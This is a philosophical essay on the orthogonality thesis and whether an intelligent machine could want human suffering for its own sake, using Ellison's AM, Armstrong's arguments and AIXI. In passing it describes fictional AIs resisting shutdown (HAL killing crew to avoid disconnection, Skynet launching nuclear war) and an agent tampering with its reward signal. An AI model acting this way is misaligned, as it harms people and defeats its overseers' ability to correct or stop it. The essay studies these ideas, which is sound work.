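# The orthogonality thesis and machine hatred: can malice be a final goal?

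## What does the orthogonality thesis claim?

The orthogonality thesis is a claim in the philosophy of artificial intelligence. It holds that a mind of more or less any level of intelligence could in principle have more or less any final goal, meaning something it wants for its own sake. On this view, a very capable machine might devote itself to curing disease or to counting grains of sand, and we couldn't tell which from its capability alone. The thesis matters to people who study the risks of advanced AI because, if it is true, they can't assume that a machine clever enough to be dangerous would also be wise enough to be kind. Whether hatred can be a final goal is a separate and harder question, because people usually explain hatred by an injury, a rivalry or some use that it has, and a machine may have none of these.

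The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the thesis its standard wording in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), which describes intelligence and final goals as "orthogonal axes along which possible agents can freely vary". The term comes from geometry, where orthogonal lines meet at right angles, so a point can move along one without moving along the other. Here one axis represents intelligence, the other represents final goals, and each point represents a logically possible agent with that combination. Bostrom's examples include odd goals such as calculating the decimals of pi indefinitely and making as many paperclips as possible. The "paperclip maximiser" is now the standard example in this literature.

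Bostrom uses "intelligence" narrowly to mean skill at prediction, planning and reasoning from ends to means. An agent is intelligent in this sense to the extent that it finds good ways of getting what it wants, whatever that is.

### Final and instrumental goals

An instrumental goal is something that an agent wants because it helps to achieve something else. The *Orthogonality* page on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book about AI risk by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, uses carpentry to illustrate the difference between instrumental and final goals. One person learns carpentry because she needs a table, while her neighbour learns it because he enjoys the work. If someone gave each of them a table, she would probably stop, because she only wanted the table, but he would carry on.

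The same test separates two poisoners. A nephew who poisons his uncle for the inheritance would stop if the uncle signed over the estate. A nephew who wants the uncle to suffer would take the estate and keep poisoning him, though until then the two might have acted identically.

Real motives are often mixed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Desire* (2009) gives the example of a father who wants his child to do well both for the child's sake and because he would lose sleep otherwise, so his desire is both final and instrumental. The entry also describes "realizer" desires, which are for things that count as instances of what a person already wants for its own sake. Someone who wants all traitors to suffer will want this particular traitor to suffer as an instance of that goal, not as a means to it. Hatred of a group often extends to individuals in this way.

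### The qualifications

The phrase "more or less" in the thesis covers several exceptions that Bostrom sets out. A very unintelligent system might be unable to have very complex goals, because complex goals take up memory. A goal may also have to connect with an agent's decision-making to count as the agent's own, and that takes processing power. Some goals also undermine the intelligence of the agent that has them. For example, a mind that can rewrite itself and urgently wants to be less intelligent will not stay intelligent for long.

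These exceptions do little to rule out malice. To aim at human suffering, an agent needs some model of people and of what hurts them. A thermostat therefore cannot be malicious, but more intelligent agents can more easily hold such a model in memory. Wanting to hurt people also does not inherently conflict with staying intelligent.

*Orthogonality Thesis*, an AI Alignment Forum entry that Yudkowsky edited with others, also rules out self-contradictory goals, such as making the number of apples on a table both even and odd, because no agent can achieve them. The thesis is only that at least one possible agent has a given goal, not that every design suits every goal. For example, AIXI-tl, a theoretical model of an agent, can only care about direct functions of its own sensory data, such as a reward signal, and its designers could not easily make it care about diamonds in the world.

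The thesis leaves open what anyone will build. Bostrom remarks in a footnote that a goal can be logically possible for a superintelligent agent without being easy to give it in practice, even for people who know how to build the intelligent part. He guesses that simple goals like calculating pi would be easier to instil than human-like values. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* also notes that any given method of growing an AI will make some preferences easier to instil and others harder. A sound argument that a hateful superintelligence is possible would therefore be almost no help in estimating how probable one is. The thesis also gives no reason to expect hostile goals over others. Bostrom lists resentment of free-riders among the motives that an evolved social species might have and that an artificial mind need not have "even to the slightest degree".

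### The weak and the strong form

Yudkowsky separates two versions of the claim with a thought experiment. Suppose that aliens credibly offer a million dollars for every paperclip that humans make. People would then want to know how many paperclips would result from following a given policy π₀ (a way of choosing actions), and how to find a policy π that produces many. Both are ordinary factual questions, and people could work on them without any special difficulty. They would still remember to eat, and they would do whatever research helped.

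The weak form of the thesis is that, since the goal can be achieved in this way, some possible agent pursues paperclips unpaid because it wants them. The strong form is that such an agent need not be twisted, inefficient or unaware of anything, and that the goal adds no difficulty beyond that of achieving it. Let U be any rule that scores outcomes. If a person could work out how to bring about outcomes with a high U when paid to do so, then an agent that wants high U for its own sake can be at least as good at it.

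The strong form could turn out to be false. Suppose an agent could keep wanting paperclips only by failing to notice how pointless they are. That failure would limit its intelligence, while a hired paperclip-maker, who knows paperclips are pointless and wants the money, would have no such limit. Yudkowsky accepts that a discovery of this kind would count against the thesis, as would a finding that some goals are especially hard for an agent to preserve when it modifies itself. He reports that the alignment researcher Paul Christiano gives some weight to the second possibility, but cautions that he may be misquoting him.

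If the final goal is harm rather than paperclips, the weak form of the thesis is that some possible agent seeks human suffering for its own sake. The strong form is that this agent could plan as coolly as a mercenary who inflicts the same suffering for pay. Someone who suspects that hatred must cloud judgement, as it often does in people, could accept the weak form but would doubt the strong one.

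### Why intelligence and not rationality

Philosophers often use "rational" to praise a person's ends as well as the way she pursues them. John Danaher, in *Bostrom on Superintelligence (1)*, a 2014 post on his blog Philosophical Disquisitions, illustrates this with someone whose great desire is to count all the blades of grass in the world. A philosopher may call that person irrational, but an economist will not, because economists ask only whether her preferences are consistent and whether she acts on them. Bostrom's "intelligence" is close to the economist's notion of rationality, plus great skill at getting results.

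Bostrom makes the same separation with a case from Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984). Parfit imagines a man who cares normally about his future pain, except pain that will fall on a Tuesday. He would choose agony on a Tuesday over the mildest ache on any other day. Parfit thinks this preference is irrational. Bostrom takes no side on that, but observes that the man is still intelligent, since he could plan impeccably to move every painful appointment to a Tuesday.

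Defining intelligence this way protects the thesis from many objections, but it also limits what the thesis can refute. The thesis makes no claim about full rationality, so it could be true even if a fully rational being could not be malicious, and it cannot refute someone who argues this. Bostrom defends the definition by arguing that, for predicting what a system will do, its skill at achieving its goals matters more than whether those goals deserve approval. Yudkowsky argues more bluntly that if a machine can build Dyson spheres, vast structures for capturing a star's energy, refusing to call it "intelligent" does not change its power.

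### Hume on belief and desire

The Humean theory of motivation, named after the eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume, holds that "motivation always requires desire", as PhilPapers summarizes it under *desire and motivation*. On this theory, a cruel agent that came to believe cruelty is wrong would be unmoved unless it also wanted to avoid doing wrong. This answers a possible objection to the orthogonality thesis, that intelligence brings knowledge and some knowledge motivates whoever has it, so a machine that learned cruelty is wrong would stop wanting to be cruel.

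Philosophers dispute the Humean theory, and Bostrom does not rest his case on it. He gives three ways in which the thesis could be true even if some beliefs do motivate by themselves. An agent might have standing desires strong enough to override the motivation those beliefs provide. A highly intelligent agent might not acquire those beliefs. Or it might be possible to build a highly capable system so alien that nothing in it corresponds to belief or desire. Danaher doubts that a committed moral realist, someone who holds that there are moral facts to discover, would accept the first, since such a person may think that moral beliefs override everything else. He finds the second harder to defeat, since an agent can be very good at getting what it wants while remaining ignorant of matters irrelevant to its goals.

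### Malice, spite, hatred and indifference

People often use these words interchangeably, but the thesis applies to them differently. Malice here means wanting another's harm for its own sake, with or without any accompanying feeling. In *Of compassion*, a section of his *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), Hume calls malice "a joy in the misery of others" that arises without enmity, and he reserves the word revenge for ill will that follows an injury. Elsewhere in the *Treatise* he treats malice as an appetite, the opposite of pity, and so as a desire for another's misery, which a machine might have without the joy.

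Spite is a final preference, at least under some conditions, for frustrating what others want. The definition follows *Making AIs less likely to be spiteful* (Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023), a report from the Center on Long-Term Risk. The report counts an agent as spiteful if it values frustrating others in general, harming those it thinks have wronged it, or harming members of a certain group. An agent that punishes only to deter is not spiteful in this sense. Malice and spite usually occur together, but not always. A malicious acquaintance might keep a smoker supplied with cigarettes because they are harmful, while a spiteful one would hide them because the smoker wants them.

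An indifferent agent gives people's welfare neither positive nor negative weight. Suppose an agent ranks outcomes by P + wH, where P measures progress on its own projects and H measures how well people fare. The agent is benevolent if w is positive, indifferent if w is zero, and malicious if w is negative. If H instead measures how far people get what they want, an agent with a negative w is spiteful. A vengeful agent's w is negative only towards people it considers offenders. Observers cannot always infer w from an agent's behaviour. Yudkowsky's paperclip maximiser, for example, has a w of zero but takes people apart to use their atoms.

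Hatred does not fit the formula because it is a lasting hostile attitude to a particular target, usually based on a judgement about that target. Hume held that people hate only other thinking beings, and only because of injuries others do. He also denied that hatred is a desire for harm. In *Of benevolence and anger*, he observed that hatred can last a long time without the hater thinking about the other person's happiness or misery, and he inferred that hatred and the desire for harm are separate passions which human nature happens to join. He could see "no contradiction" in a creature whose hatred came with a wish for its enemy's happiness.

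If Hume is right about this, the thesis applies more directly to malice and spite than to hatred. Yudkowsky limits it to goals about outcomes and excludes any "goal" that dictates how the agent must think while pursuing them. Human suffering is an outcome, but a hostile judgement about humanity is a way of thinking, so showing that a machine could want humans to suffer would not by itself show that it could hold such a judgement.

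### Three senses of "arbitrary"

People who find the paperclip goal absurd tend to call it arbitrary, and they say the same of unprovoked hatred. "Arbitrary" can mean that a goal serves no further end, that no reason supports it, or that nothing caused it.

In the first sense every final goal is arbitrary, including a parent's love. The second and third senses correspond to a distinction in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016) between normative reasons, which count in favour of an action, and explanatory reasons, which explain why it happens. A third kind, motivating reasons, are the considerations in light of which a person acts. Othello kills Desdemona, thinking she has been unfaithful. She has not, so her supposed infidelity gives him no normative reason to kill her. It is still his motivating reason, and his believing it explains the killing.

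A desire can likewise have a cause without any reasoning behind it. On one theory in the Stanford Encyclopedia's entry on desire, a baby who is regularly fed and changed after its mother appears will come to want her presence for its own sake, by association alone. Hume's use of "arbitrary" fits this pattern, since he calls the wish for an enemy's misery "an arbitrary and original instinct implanted in our nature", and an implanted instinct has a cause.

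Suppose a woman's business partner forged her signature and ruined her. Ten years later she wants him to fail, although she would gain nothing from it. Her grudge is arbitrary in the first sense, since it serves no further end. It has a clear cause, and the wrong he did her may also be a reason for it, though philosophers disagree about whether a wrong can ever justify wanting someone to suffer. Now suppose that a clerk forged the signature and the partner was innocent. Her grudge loses that possible reason, as Othello's jealousy does, but it still has a cause, because she still believes her partner did it. If instead she wants him to fail only so that she can win a contract they are both bidding for, her wish serves a further end and is not a grudge.

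A grudge with no cause is hard even to describe. If a blow to the head left someone hating a stranger, the blow would be the cause. A machine's goals also have causes, since they come from its code, its training or a fault in either. A machine might want people to suffer without having a grievance against them or any further use for their suffering, but an engineer could still, in principle, find out how it came to want that.

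## Why does AM hate, and what can a fictional machine show?

In Harlan Ellison's short story "I Have No Mouth, and I Must Scream", a computer that calls itself AM kills all but five people and tortures the survivors for more than a century. The story appeared in *IF: Worlds of Science Fiction* in March 1967 and won a Hugo Award the next year. AM combines great intelligence with a desire to make people suffer, as the orthogonality thesis allows. But Ellison also gave AM a past, which complicates its use as an example.

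### The story

During a third world war, the Americans, the Russians and the Chinese each build a vast underground computer to run the fighting. The computers link themselves together, become conscious and kill everyone on Earth except four men and a woman. AM holds these five inside its caverns, prolongs their lives and stops them from killing themselves. When the story opens, they have been there for 109 years.

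The Encyclopedia.com and LitCharts study guides to *I Have No Mouth, and I Must Scream* give much the same account of the plot. The captives make a long walk in search of canned food. On the way AM blinds Benny, a former professor whose body it has already made apelike, and sends a monstrous bird whose wings raise a hurricane. The cans are real, but AM has supplied nothing to open them with. Benny, mad with hunger, begins to eat the face of another captive, Gorrister. Ted, the narrator, then realizes that death is the only way out. He kills Benny and Gorrister with a spear of ice, Ellen kills Nimdok, and Ted kills Ellen. AM cannot bring the dead back. It turns Ted into a soft, mouthless blob that cannot kill itself, but leaves his mind intact.

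In a speech shown to Ted in neon letters on a steel pillar, AM describes how much it hates humans but not why. The neuroscientist Susana Martinez-Conde quotes the speech in Scientific American's *Neuroscience in Fiction*. AM says its printed circuits run 387.44 million miles, and that the word "hate" engraved on every minute fraction of that length would not equal a billionth of its hatred for humans.

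Ted explains why AM hates. The literary critic John B. Ower, in *Manacle-Forged Minds* (1974), quotes his account of how humans made AM conscious by accident: "We had allowed him to think, but to do nothing with it." AM could not wander or belong anywhere. It killed its makers in a frenzy and found that it was still trapped.

Readers have reason to doubt Ted. He insists that AM has left his mind alone, while also claiming that the other four are plotting against him, and then he breaks down crying. Diane Andrews Henningfeld, in a critical essay on the Encyclopedia.com page, compares him to Edgar Allan Poe's mad narrators, except that Poe's readers can usually work out what really happened. Ellison's readers have no independent view of events and can't even be sure that the other captives exist. Some editions print blocks of punched tape as AM's own voice, but these only spell out "I think,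 therefore I am" in English and Latin.

The timing of Ted's explanation is also suspicious, because he arrives at it just after AM has forced its way into his brain. In LitCharts's reading, Ted realizes it himself, while in Ower's, AM discloses it to him. If Ower is right, the explanation is AM's own justification, reported by a victim whose thoughts AM can alter.

### Is AM's hatred arbitrary?

If we take Ted at his word for now, the torture doesn't help AM achieve anything else. The war is over, no one else is left to deter, and the captives have nothing to offer in exchange for better treatment. AM's treatment of the survivors is better evidence of malice than killing everyone would have been. An indifferent machine might kill everyone to clear some space, and a frightened one might do it for safety. But a machine that gave the survivors' welfare no weight would have had no reason to keep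 them alive and in pain.

AM has probably come to want its captives' suffering as an end in itself, whatever else it also gets from it. A sceptic could answer that AM tortures them to relieve its own frustration, which would make their suffering a means. Ower gives this some support, since he reads the cruelty as compensation, with AM playing God to forget what it cannot do. But he also thinks the cruelty only magnifies AM's pain. If AM wanted only relief, a century of failure should have led such a capable planner to try something else. The question remains unsettled because nobody in Ellison's story tests whether AM would let the captives go if it were offered a body or a companion.

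AM has a reason for its hatred, or at least something it treats as a reason. Humans made it conscious and left it with nothing to do. This may not justify anything, since Ted says that the harm was inadvertent, and the captives are hard to blame for it. Gorrister was a conscientious objector before AM took him, so it makes little sense to punish him for building a war machine. AM torments him only because he belongs to the species that wronged it.

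The hatred also has a cause, but the story gives two accounts of it. In the neon speech AM talks of "how much I've come to hate you since I began to live", which suggests that the hatred grew. Ted, however, speaks of an "innate loathing" that all machines have always had for the soft creatures who built them. Martinez-Conde takes Ted's phrase as the story's explanation of AM's actions, while Ower thinks the loathing hides envy and a sense of inferiority. An innate loathing would need no injury to provoke it, so it would be much closer to malice without a reason. But Ellison gives far more weight to the injury.

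So AM is an example of malice as a final goal, but a poor example of malice without a reason. Hume would probably have called it vengeful rather than malicious.

AM is also an awkward example of the strong form of the orthogonality thesis, which holds that an agent that hates people could plan their suffering as well as one hired to cause it. AM's tortures show expert knowledge of human bodies and fears, and Ower credits it with a "rational madness" like that of Iago in *Othello*. But AM killed billions of people in a rage, and an agent that coolly wanted as much human suffering as possible would have kept them alive to suffer. AM later lost four of its five remaining victims because it failed to react while Ted and Ellen were killing them. Someone who believes that hatred clouds judgement could cite AM in support.

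### Rival explanations of the hatred

Some readers see AM as a reflection of the people who made it. Ower calls it humanity's "shadow", a magnified copy of its makers' failings that came out of a global war and can only return the hatred that went into it. An essay in the student newspaper Technician (2025) calls AM "a mirror of the society that built it" and adds that AM was trained on human knowledge. Being trained on human knowledge fits today's language models, which learn from text that people wrote, better than it fits Ellison's military computers. Such text includes many stories about villainous machines, and one fine-tuned model has praised AM. The plot also counts against a simple version of this reading. If the computers had copied their makers' hatreds, the American one should have hated the Russians and the Chinese, but the three machines merge and turn on everybody.

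Another reading, based on Ted's account, is that AM is a prisoner taking revenge. Ellison encouraged this view in a 2013 interview, comparing AM to an unloved child whose family ignores it. The reading explains why AM blames all of humanity. It also explains the ending, in which AM leaves Ted with a working mind and almost no way to act or speak, the same condition AM complains of. Ower observes that the story's title describes AM as well as Ted. He also thinks that AM envies its captives' ability to die, which would account for its fury when four of them do.

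The weakness of the prisoner reading is that a lack of freedom only hurts an agent that wants to be free. Being unable to wander would not bother a machine that wanted only more digits of pi. AM must already have wanted to move about and belong somewhere before humans could frustrate it, and Ted never explains how a computer for running wars got those wishes. Martinez-Conde calls AM's motive the "stickiest point" in the story for a similar reason. She notes that many writers treat feelings and drives as automatic results of self-awareness, but she thinks it at least as plausible that a conscious machine without emotions would do nothing at all.

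Encyclopedia.com puts more emphasis on AM's original job. People built the computers as weapons and gave them the ability to reason but no ethics, so when the machines became conscious, they could kill and had no values to restrain them. Once AM had killed its creators, it had no purpose left and fell back on replaying its revenge. This explains the extermination better than the torture that follows. A weapon might go on killing after its war ended, but its job wouldn't require keeping a few enemies alive for a century to hurt them.

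More recently, one forum writer said they never understood why AM hated humans until they saw the results of reinforcement learning from human feedback, a training method in which people's judgements of a model's answers shape its later responses. In the writer's view, language models seem to want to answer in certain ways, know that they are not allowed to, and often cannot even explain the restriction. The writer admits that nobody knows what it is like to be such a model and that there may be "nothing behind the curtain".

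The comparison assumes that training leaves a model's wishes intact and only blocks their expression, which would put the model in something like AM's position, with wishes it cannot act on. If training instead changes what the model is disposed to do, there may be no frustrated wish. The forum writer relies on models that users have manipulated into describing their own constraints, but a model might produce such a description because the user was trying to elicit one.

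### HAL, Skynet and Colossus

Most dangerous machines in fiction have motives other than hatred. The clearest contrast with AM is HAL 9000, the ship's computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968). In Arthur C. Clarke's novel, as Ower summarizes it, HAL knows the voyage's true purpose and has orders to hide it from the two astronauts who are awake. HAL's basic function is to give accurate information, so keeping the secret produces something like guilt. It tries to cut radio contact with Earth because that contact prolongs the conflict between its function and its orders. It kills one astronaut, Poole, to conceal what it has done to the antenna. When the other, Bowman, threatens to disconnect it, HAL panics and tries to kill everyone left.

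Each of these acts is a means to something else. Ower adds that HAL's designers never told it that disconnection was reversible. HAL believed it was about to stop existing for good, and it would have had much less reason to attack the rest of the crew if someone had corrected that belief. It is not obvious that any similar information would have saved AM's victims. HAL neither hates nor pities the astronauts, and after killing Poole it remarks that he was an excellent crew member.

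Skynet, the military network in the *Terminator* films, does far more damage than HAL for a similar reason. In *Terminator 2: Judgment Day* (1991), its operators try to shut it down when it becomes self-aware, and it responds by starting a nuclear war. Viewers usually see this as self-defence. *Classification Schemas for Artificial Intelligence Failures* (2019), which sorts real and fictional failures into types, treats the series as the model for most screen stories about AI going wrong.

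The same work also describes machines that pursue peace, a goal many people share, through bad plans that harm people. In the 1970 film *Colossus: The Forbin Project*, a computer imprisons humanity to end conflict. VIKI in the film *I, Robot* and the robots in Jack Williamson's novelette "With Folded Hands" (1947) have the same aim.

Colossus begins much as AM does. It is an American defence computer that links up with its Soviet counterpart and escapes human control. But the linked computers in the film want to stop wars, whereas Ellison's want revenge. In Robert Heinlein's *The Moon Is a Harsh Mistress* (1966), a computer that becomes conscious by accident makes friends with people and helps them in a revolution. According to Encyclopedia.com, the critic Charles Sullivan compares Heinlein's machine with AM and concludes that the two represent what people "hope or fear computers will become".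 A writer chose each of these outcomes, so counting them would teach an engineer nothing about what a newly conscious computer would do.

### What can a story show?

Eliezer Yudkowsky calls the mistake of treating such plots as data "generalization from fictional evidence". He coined the phrase in a 2003 talk, according to LessWrong's *Generalization From Fictional Evidence*, and set out the argument in *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence* (2007). He complains that when he brings up advanced AI, people mention *The Terminator*, *The Matrix* or Isaac Asimov's robots more than half the time. They treat these stories as historical cases from another planet and ask whether the same thing will happen here, even though they don't believe the stories are true.

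Part of his argument concerns what makes a good story. He quotes Bostrom's remark that nobody makes films in which humankind suddenly goes extinct without warning, even though this may be much more probable than a war that human heroes win. A writer who, like Ellison, wants a first-person account of life after the extermination needs a survivor and a reason for the machine to spare that survivor. AM's hatred is a convenient reason. Indifferent machines may be rarer in fiction than hateful ones simply because a story about an indifferent machine would tend to end when it had killed everyone.

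Yudkowsky also points out that novelists cannot write in probabilities. In his parody, a hero carries a titanium sword with 30 per cent probability, an iron crowbar with 20 per cent and a black disc from Stonehenge with 45 per cent. A real author has to pick one, and do the same for every other detail. Readers then remember all the chosen details under one name, as though they were a single possibility.

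The story of AM makes at least six separate assumptions: the computers link up, they become conscious, they resent their condition, they blame humanity for it, they gain the power to kill everyone, and they choose to keep a few people alive to torture. As an illustration, if each step had an even chance of happening once the earlier ones had happened, the chance of all six would be (1/2)⁶, or 1 in 64. Some of the steps surely have much less than an even chance.

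Yudkowsky makes a related argument about where the idea came from. He measures evidence in bits, each of which doubles the odds in favour of a hypothesis. He treats a scenario as detailed as *The Matrix* as a 100-bit proposition, so its odds before any evidence are about 1 to 2¹⁰⁰. After 98 bits of evidence the odds are 1 to 4, and ten more bits bring them to 256 to 1. Nearly all the evidence is therefore needed just to make the scenario worth considering. Someone who starts by asking whether AI will put people in capsules has skipped gathering that evidence. So has someone who asks whether a machine will hate us as AM does without first asking why its goals should involve people's suffering.

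Yudkowsky also worries that *The Matrix* leads people to argue over who would win a long war between two sides, and not to ask how many different kinds of mind an AI could have. He admits that fiction once misled him too. Someone cited a character from a Vernor Vinge novel, an advanced traveller who did not seem very powerful, as a sign that brain-computer interfaces would add little to intelligence. Yudkowsky objected that the character had lost most of his hardware, then realized that he was treating a fictional man's condition as fact. He could properly have said only that Vinge chose to write the character that way, which might or might not reflect Vinge's real expectations.

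Defenders of fiction can accept all of this, because it concerns forecasting. Yudkowsky himself states a modest version of their case, that science fiction writers have already done some thinking about the future and it would be wasteful to ignore it. A better defence is that stories supply cases to think about. In a 1983 collection quoted by Encyclopedia.com, Robert E. Myers argued that science fiction becomes philosophically interesting when its ideas lead readers to examine their concepts and assumptions. A situation can also test a robot's judgement even if it will never occur, and *SciFi-Benchmark* (2025) draws on science fiction to improve robots' behaviour. Its list of works has more than 700 entries, including Asimov's "The Evitable Conflict" and a television episode by Ellison.

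Philosophers often rely on invented cases. Parfit's man who ignores pain on Tuesdays is fictional, and so are the aliens who pay for paperclips in Yudkowsky's own argument for the orthogonality thesis. The paperclip case differs from AM's mainly in how much it includes. Yudkowsky changes only the price of paperclips and argues openly about what follows, while Ellison changes dozens of things at once and has no duty to argue for any of them.

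The fact that AM is fictional matters less for the orthogonality thesis than it would for a forecast, because the thesis concerns only what is possible. A coherent description of a hateful agent is relevant evidence for that, though more stories about hateful machines would not make one more probable. Ted's unreliability as a narrator also matters little here, because even if he is wrong about AM, readers can still ask whether a machine like the one he describes could exist.

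The evidence is still fairly weak, because fiction can make impossible things seem coherent. An author can write that a mathematician found the largest prime number, and the sentence will read well. Ellison never explains how AM's goals work or how they produce its decisions, and those missing details could contain a contradiction. A reader can reasonably say only that the story has no obvious contradiction, so an argument that such an agent is possible has to come from somewhere else.

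AM is more useful to philosophers if they delete the passages about being trapped and keep everything else, so that AM tortures the same people with the same skill but has no complaint against anyone. Ellison did the opposite when he returned to the material. The original story doesn't explain why AM chose these particular captives, and The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *I Have No Mouth, and I Must Scream* describes that missing explanation as the central question of the video game he scripted and helped design in 1995. Audiences want to know why a villain acts, and authors usually tell them. Many readers would probably find the edited AM harder to believe in, perhaps because hatred really does need a grievance, or perhaps only because they expect a villain to have one.

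## Could an intelligent agent want harm for its own sake?

Defenders of the orthogonality thesis need to show that an agent like AM, but with no complaint against anyone, is possible. Of their two main arguments, the one in Stuart Armstrong's *General Purpose Intelligence* begins with an idealised agent and works down to machines that people might build. The other, which appears in Yudkowsky's writing and in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, begins with what people can do for money. Both arguments mostly use bland goals such as making paperclips, and malice raises some problems that those goals don't.

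### Armstrong's three steps

Armstrong argues that a highly intelligent agent can exist with more or less any final goal, with exceptions much like Bostrom's. By his informal test, an agent has a goal if it reaches similar outcomes from very different starting points. For example, a machine that ends up making ice cream in any circumstances has ice cream among its goals. A machine that ended up hurting people in any circumstances would also pass, but the test doesn't show whether it wanted the harm for its own sake.

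His first step concerns agents that can exist in theory. The main example is AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical definition of an ideal learner. AIXI takes actions and receives observations and a numerical reward, but starts without information about how its world works or what earns the reward. As *From AGI to ASI* (2026) explains, it treats every computable combination of world and reward rule as a hypothesis and gives simpler hypotheses exponentially more initial probability, or weight. A hypothesis whose description is ten bits shorter than another's starts with about 2¹⁰, or 1,024, times the weight. AIXI adjusts the weights as observations come in, then picks the policy π that maximizes Σ w(ν)V(π, ν). The sum is over all hypotheses, w(ν) is the weight of hypothesis ν, and V(π, ν) is the average total reward π would earn if ν were true.

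AIXI learns the same way whatever it is rewarded for. Armstrong argues that any measurable goal can be paired with a reward signal. If AIXI were rewarded whenever people suffered, it would learn to make them suffer by the same method it would otherwise use to learn medicine.

Armstrong calls AIXI the best possible agent of its kind, but it is best only on average over all computable environments, and its performance depends on its prior, the starting weights it gives those environments. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) describes a "dogmatic prior" that makes AIXI so sure that leaving some fixed routine will end all reward forever that it may never try anything better. But a bad prior would handicap a kind agent as much as a cruel one, so this gives no particular reason to doubt that malice is possible.

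A bigger problem is that AIXI pursues the reward itself, not what the reward is meant to track. If it were rewarded for causing suffering but could tamper with the reward signal, it would no longer have a reason to harm anyone. That makes it more like a paid torturer than a malicious agent. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) partly addresses this problem by extending AIXI from rewards to any continuous utility function, and proves that an optimal policy exists for the extended agent. Someone would still have to define suffering in terms the agent could apply to what it observes.

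AIXI also can't run on any computer, so Armstrong imagines a super-agent like AIXI that has some goal G and designs an AI to pursue G in our world. If the super-agent succeeds, that AI is physically possible even though the super-agent is not. He then lists what a critic of the thesis has to believe about at least one goal, for example that a highly motivated society with huge resources and a million years to work would fail to design an efficient AI with that goal. The society's motive could be a threat from a powerful being that promises never to switch the AI on, so its engineers would have no moral reason to hold back.

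These consequences make it awkward to deny that a capable, cruel machine could exist, but they don't quite refute the denial. The super-agent can only find a design if one exists, and Armstrong says that the later claims on his list follow from the first, that no efficient real-world algorithm with goal G can exist. A critic with a good argument for that first claim can accept the rest. Yudkowsky's argument from the number of possible minds has a similar weakness. If a million bits are enough to describe a mind, the claim that no mind is malicious has 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ chances to be false. He admits that this argument would work equally well for any other property of minds, but if a property is contradictory, no mind can have it, however many minds are possible.

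Armstrong's second step is about AI of roughly human ability. In some designs, a programmer could replace an explicit utility function, but neural networks and people don't have one, so he turns to goals that people already have, such as those of serial killers and the crowds who once enjoyed public executions. He argues that if even one person has ever had a goal, people who can build human-level AI could build one with that goal, most obviously by digitally copying the person's brain. This is the most direct route to a malicious machine, provided that at least one cruel person has wanted suffering for its own sake and not for the thrill or the power.

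Armstrong also describes an "anti-agent", whose only goal is to thwart the plans of one other agent. He says that vengeful people already come close to this, and that an AI could go further by continuing to ruin its enemy's country after the enemy had died. An anti-agent is spiteful by definition, and Armstrong treats it as just another way to extend the range of goals an AI could have.

Armstrong thinks the thesis looks most vulnerable at the third step, to superintelligent machines. People would have to create a superintelligence through some process, such as directed evolution or self-improvement, and that process might not be able to produce every goal. He separates the claim that some large categories of goals are out of reach from the stronger claim that all superintelligences would end up with one of a few goals. He finds the stronger claim very unlikely, and quotes an online commenter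 who asked how good a chess computer would have to get before it started feeding the hungry.

His best argument uses an Oracle, a superintelligent AI that accurately answers questions about what would happen if someone took a given action. Suppose a human-level AI wants people to suffer. It asks the Oracle about each of its options and takes the one that would cause the most suffering. Together, the two amount to a superintelligent agent with a malicious goal, even if the Oracle itself doesn't want anyone to suffer. So anyone who thinks a superintelligence can't be malicious has to explain why an Oracle is impossible, or why a malicious AI couldn't consult one. The malicious AI might ask poor questions, since it can only ask about options it has thought of, but it could also ask the Oracle which options it had missed.

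Armstrong doesn't claim to have proved the thesis for machines we could build. For those, he argues only that high intelligence puts "extremely little constraint" on an agent's goals. An earlier draft of *General purpose intelligence* said that people who can build human-level AI could build it "with any goal", but the published version says "an extremely broad spectrum of goals". *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* objects that he starts with theoretical possibility and then adds to it, and that the word "orthogonal" encourages readers to infer a statistical claim. "Little constraint" can sound like a claim that cruel machines are as likely as kind ones, but nothing in his three steps supports that.

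### The payment argument

In Yudkowsky's example, aliens pay for paperclips. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* uses tiny titanium cubes instead and adds a parent who has to sell them to feed a family. The parent might find the cubes boring but would keep making them. The parent's reasoning about how to make more cubes is sound whether or not cubes are worth making. The book claims that for every mind that could produce cubes efficiently for pay, another possible mind has the same calculations "hooked right into the action system".

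To apply this argument to harm, we need an agent that could work out how to hurt people if the pay were good enough. Such agents exist, since Armstrong lists organising the logistics of genocide among the things people will do for a salary. The work must also consist of factual questions, such as how many people a plan would hurt and which plan would hurt the most. The answers don't depend on why anyone asks, so it seems that another agent could ask the same questions and act on the answers without being paid.

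Armstrong suggests that even a moral AI that loves humans would pursue most goals for a day in return for a sufficiently good reward afterwards. That seems right if the goal is making paperclips. But a kind agent might refuse to torture anyone, because the reward would have to outweigh the torture by the agent's own standards, and perhaps no reward would. The argument can still hold, because it needs only one capable agent that would accept the reward.

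### Agents A and B

Suppose agent A wants money, and a sponsor pays it £10 for every human preference it frustrates. Agent B's final goal is to frustrate as many human preferences as possible. Let F(π) be the number of preferences that plan π would frustrate on average. A ranks plans by 10 × F(π), and B ranks them by F(π). Multiplying every score by ten doesn't change their order, so both agents choose the same plan.

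Suppose A and B can either cancel a village fair, which would certainly disappoint 300 people, or try to cut the power during a cup final, which has an even chance of disappointing 900. The fair is worth £3,000 to A, and the power cut is worth £4,500 on average. B scores them at 300 and 450, so both agents try to cut the power. Both also have to think carefully before killing anyone, because a death frustrates many preferences at once but leaves the victim with no future preferences to frustrate.

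The match depends on A valuing each extra pound equally. If A instead valued money by its square root, as a cautious agent might, the certain £3,000 would score about 55 and the even chance of £9,000 about 47, so A would cancel the fair. An unpaid agent could still match A's choices, but it would have to value frustrated preferences by their square root, which B does not do.

The clearest difference between A and B is that A would stop if the sponsor stopped paying, while B would carry on. The villagers could also pay A to stop by offering more than the sponsor does, but B would take their money only if it could use the money to frustrate more people. A would be willing to forge its records and collect the fee without disappointing anyone, whereas B would gain nothing from a false count. If A's contract ran for five years, A would have no reason to plant trees that would block everyone's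 view in thirty years, but B might.

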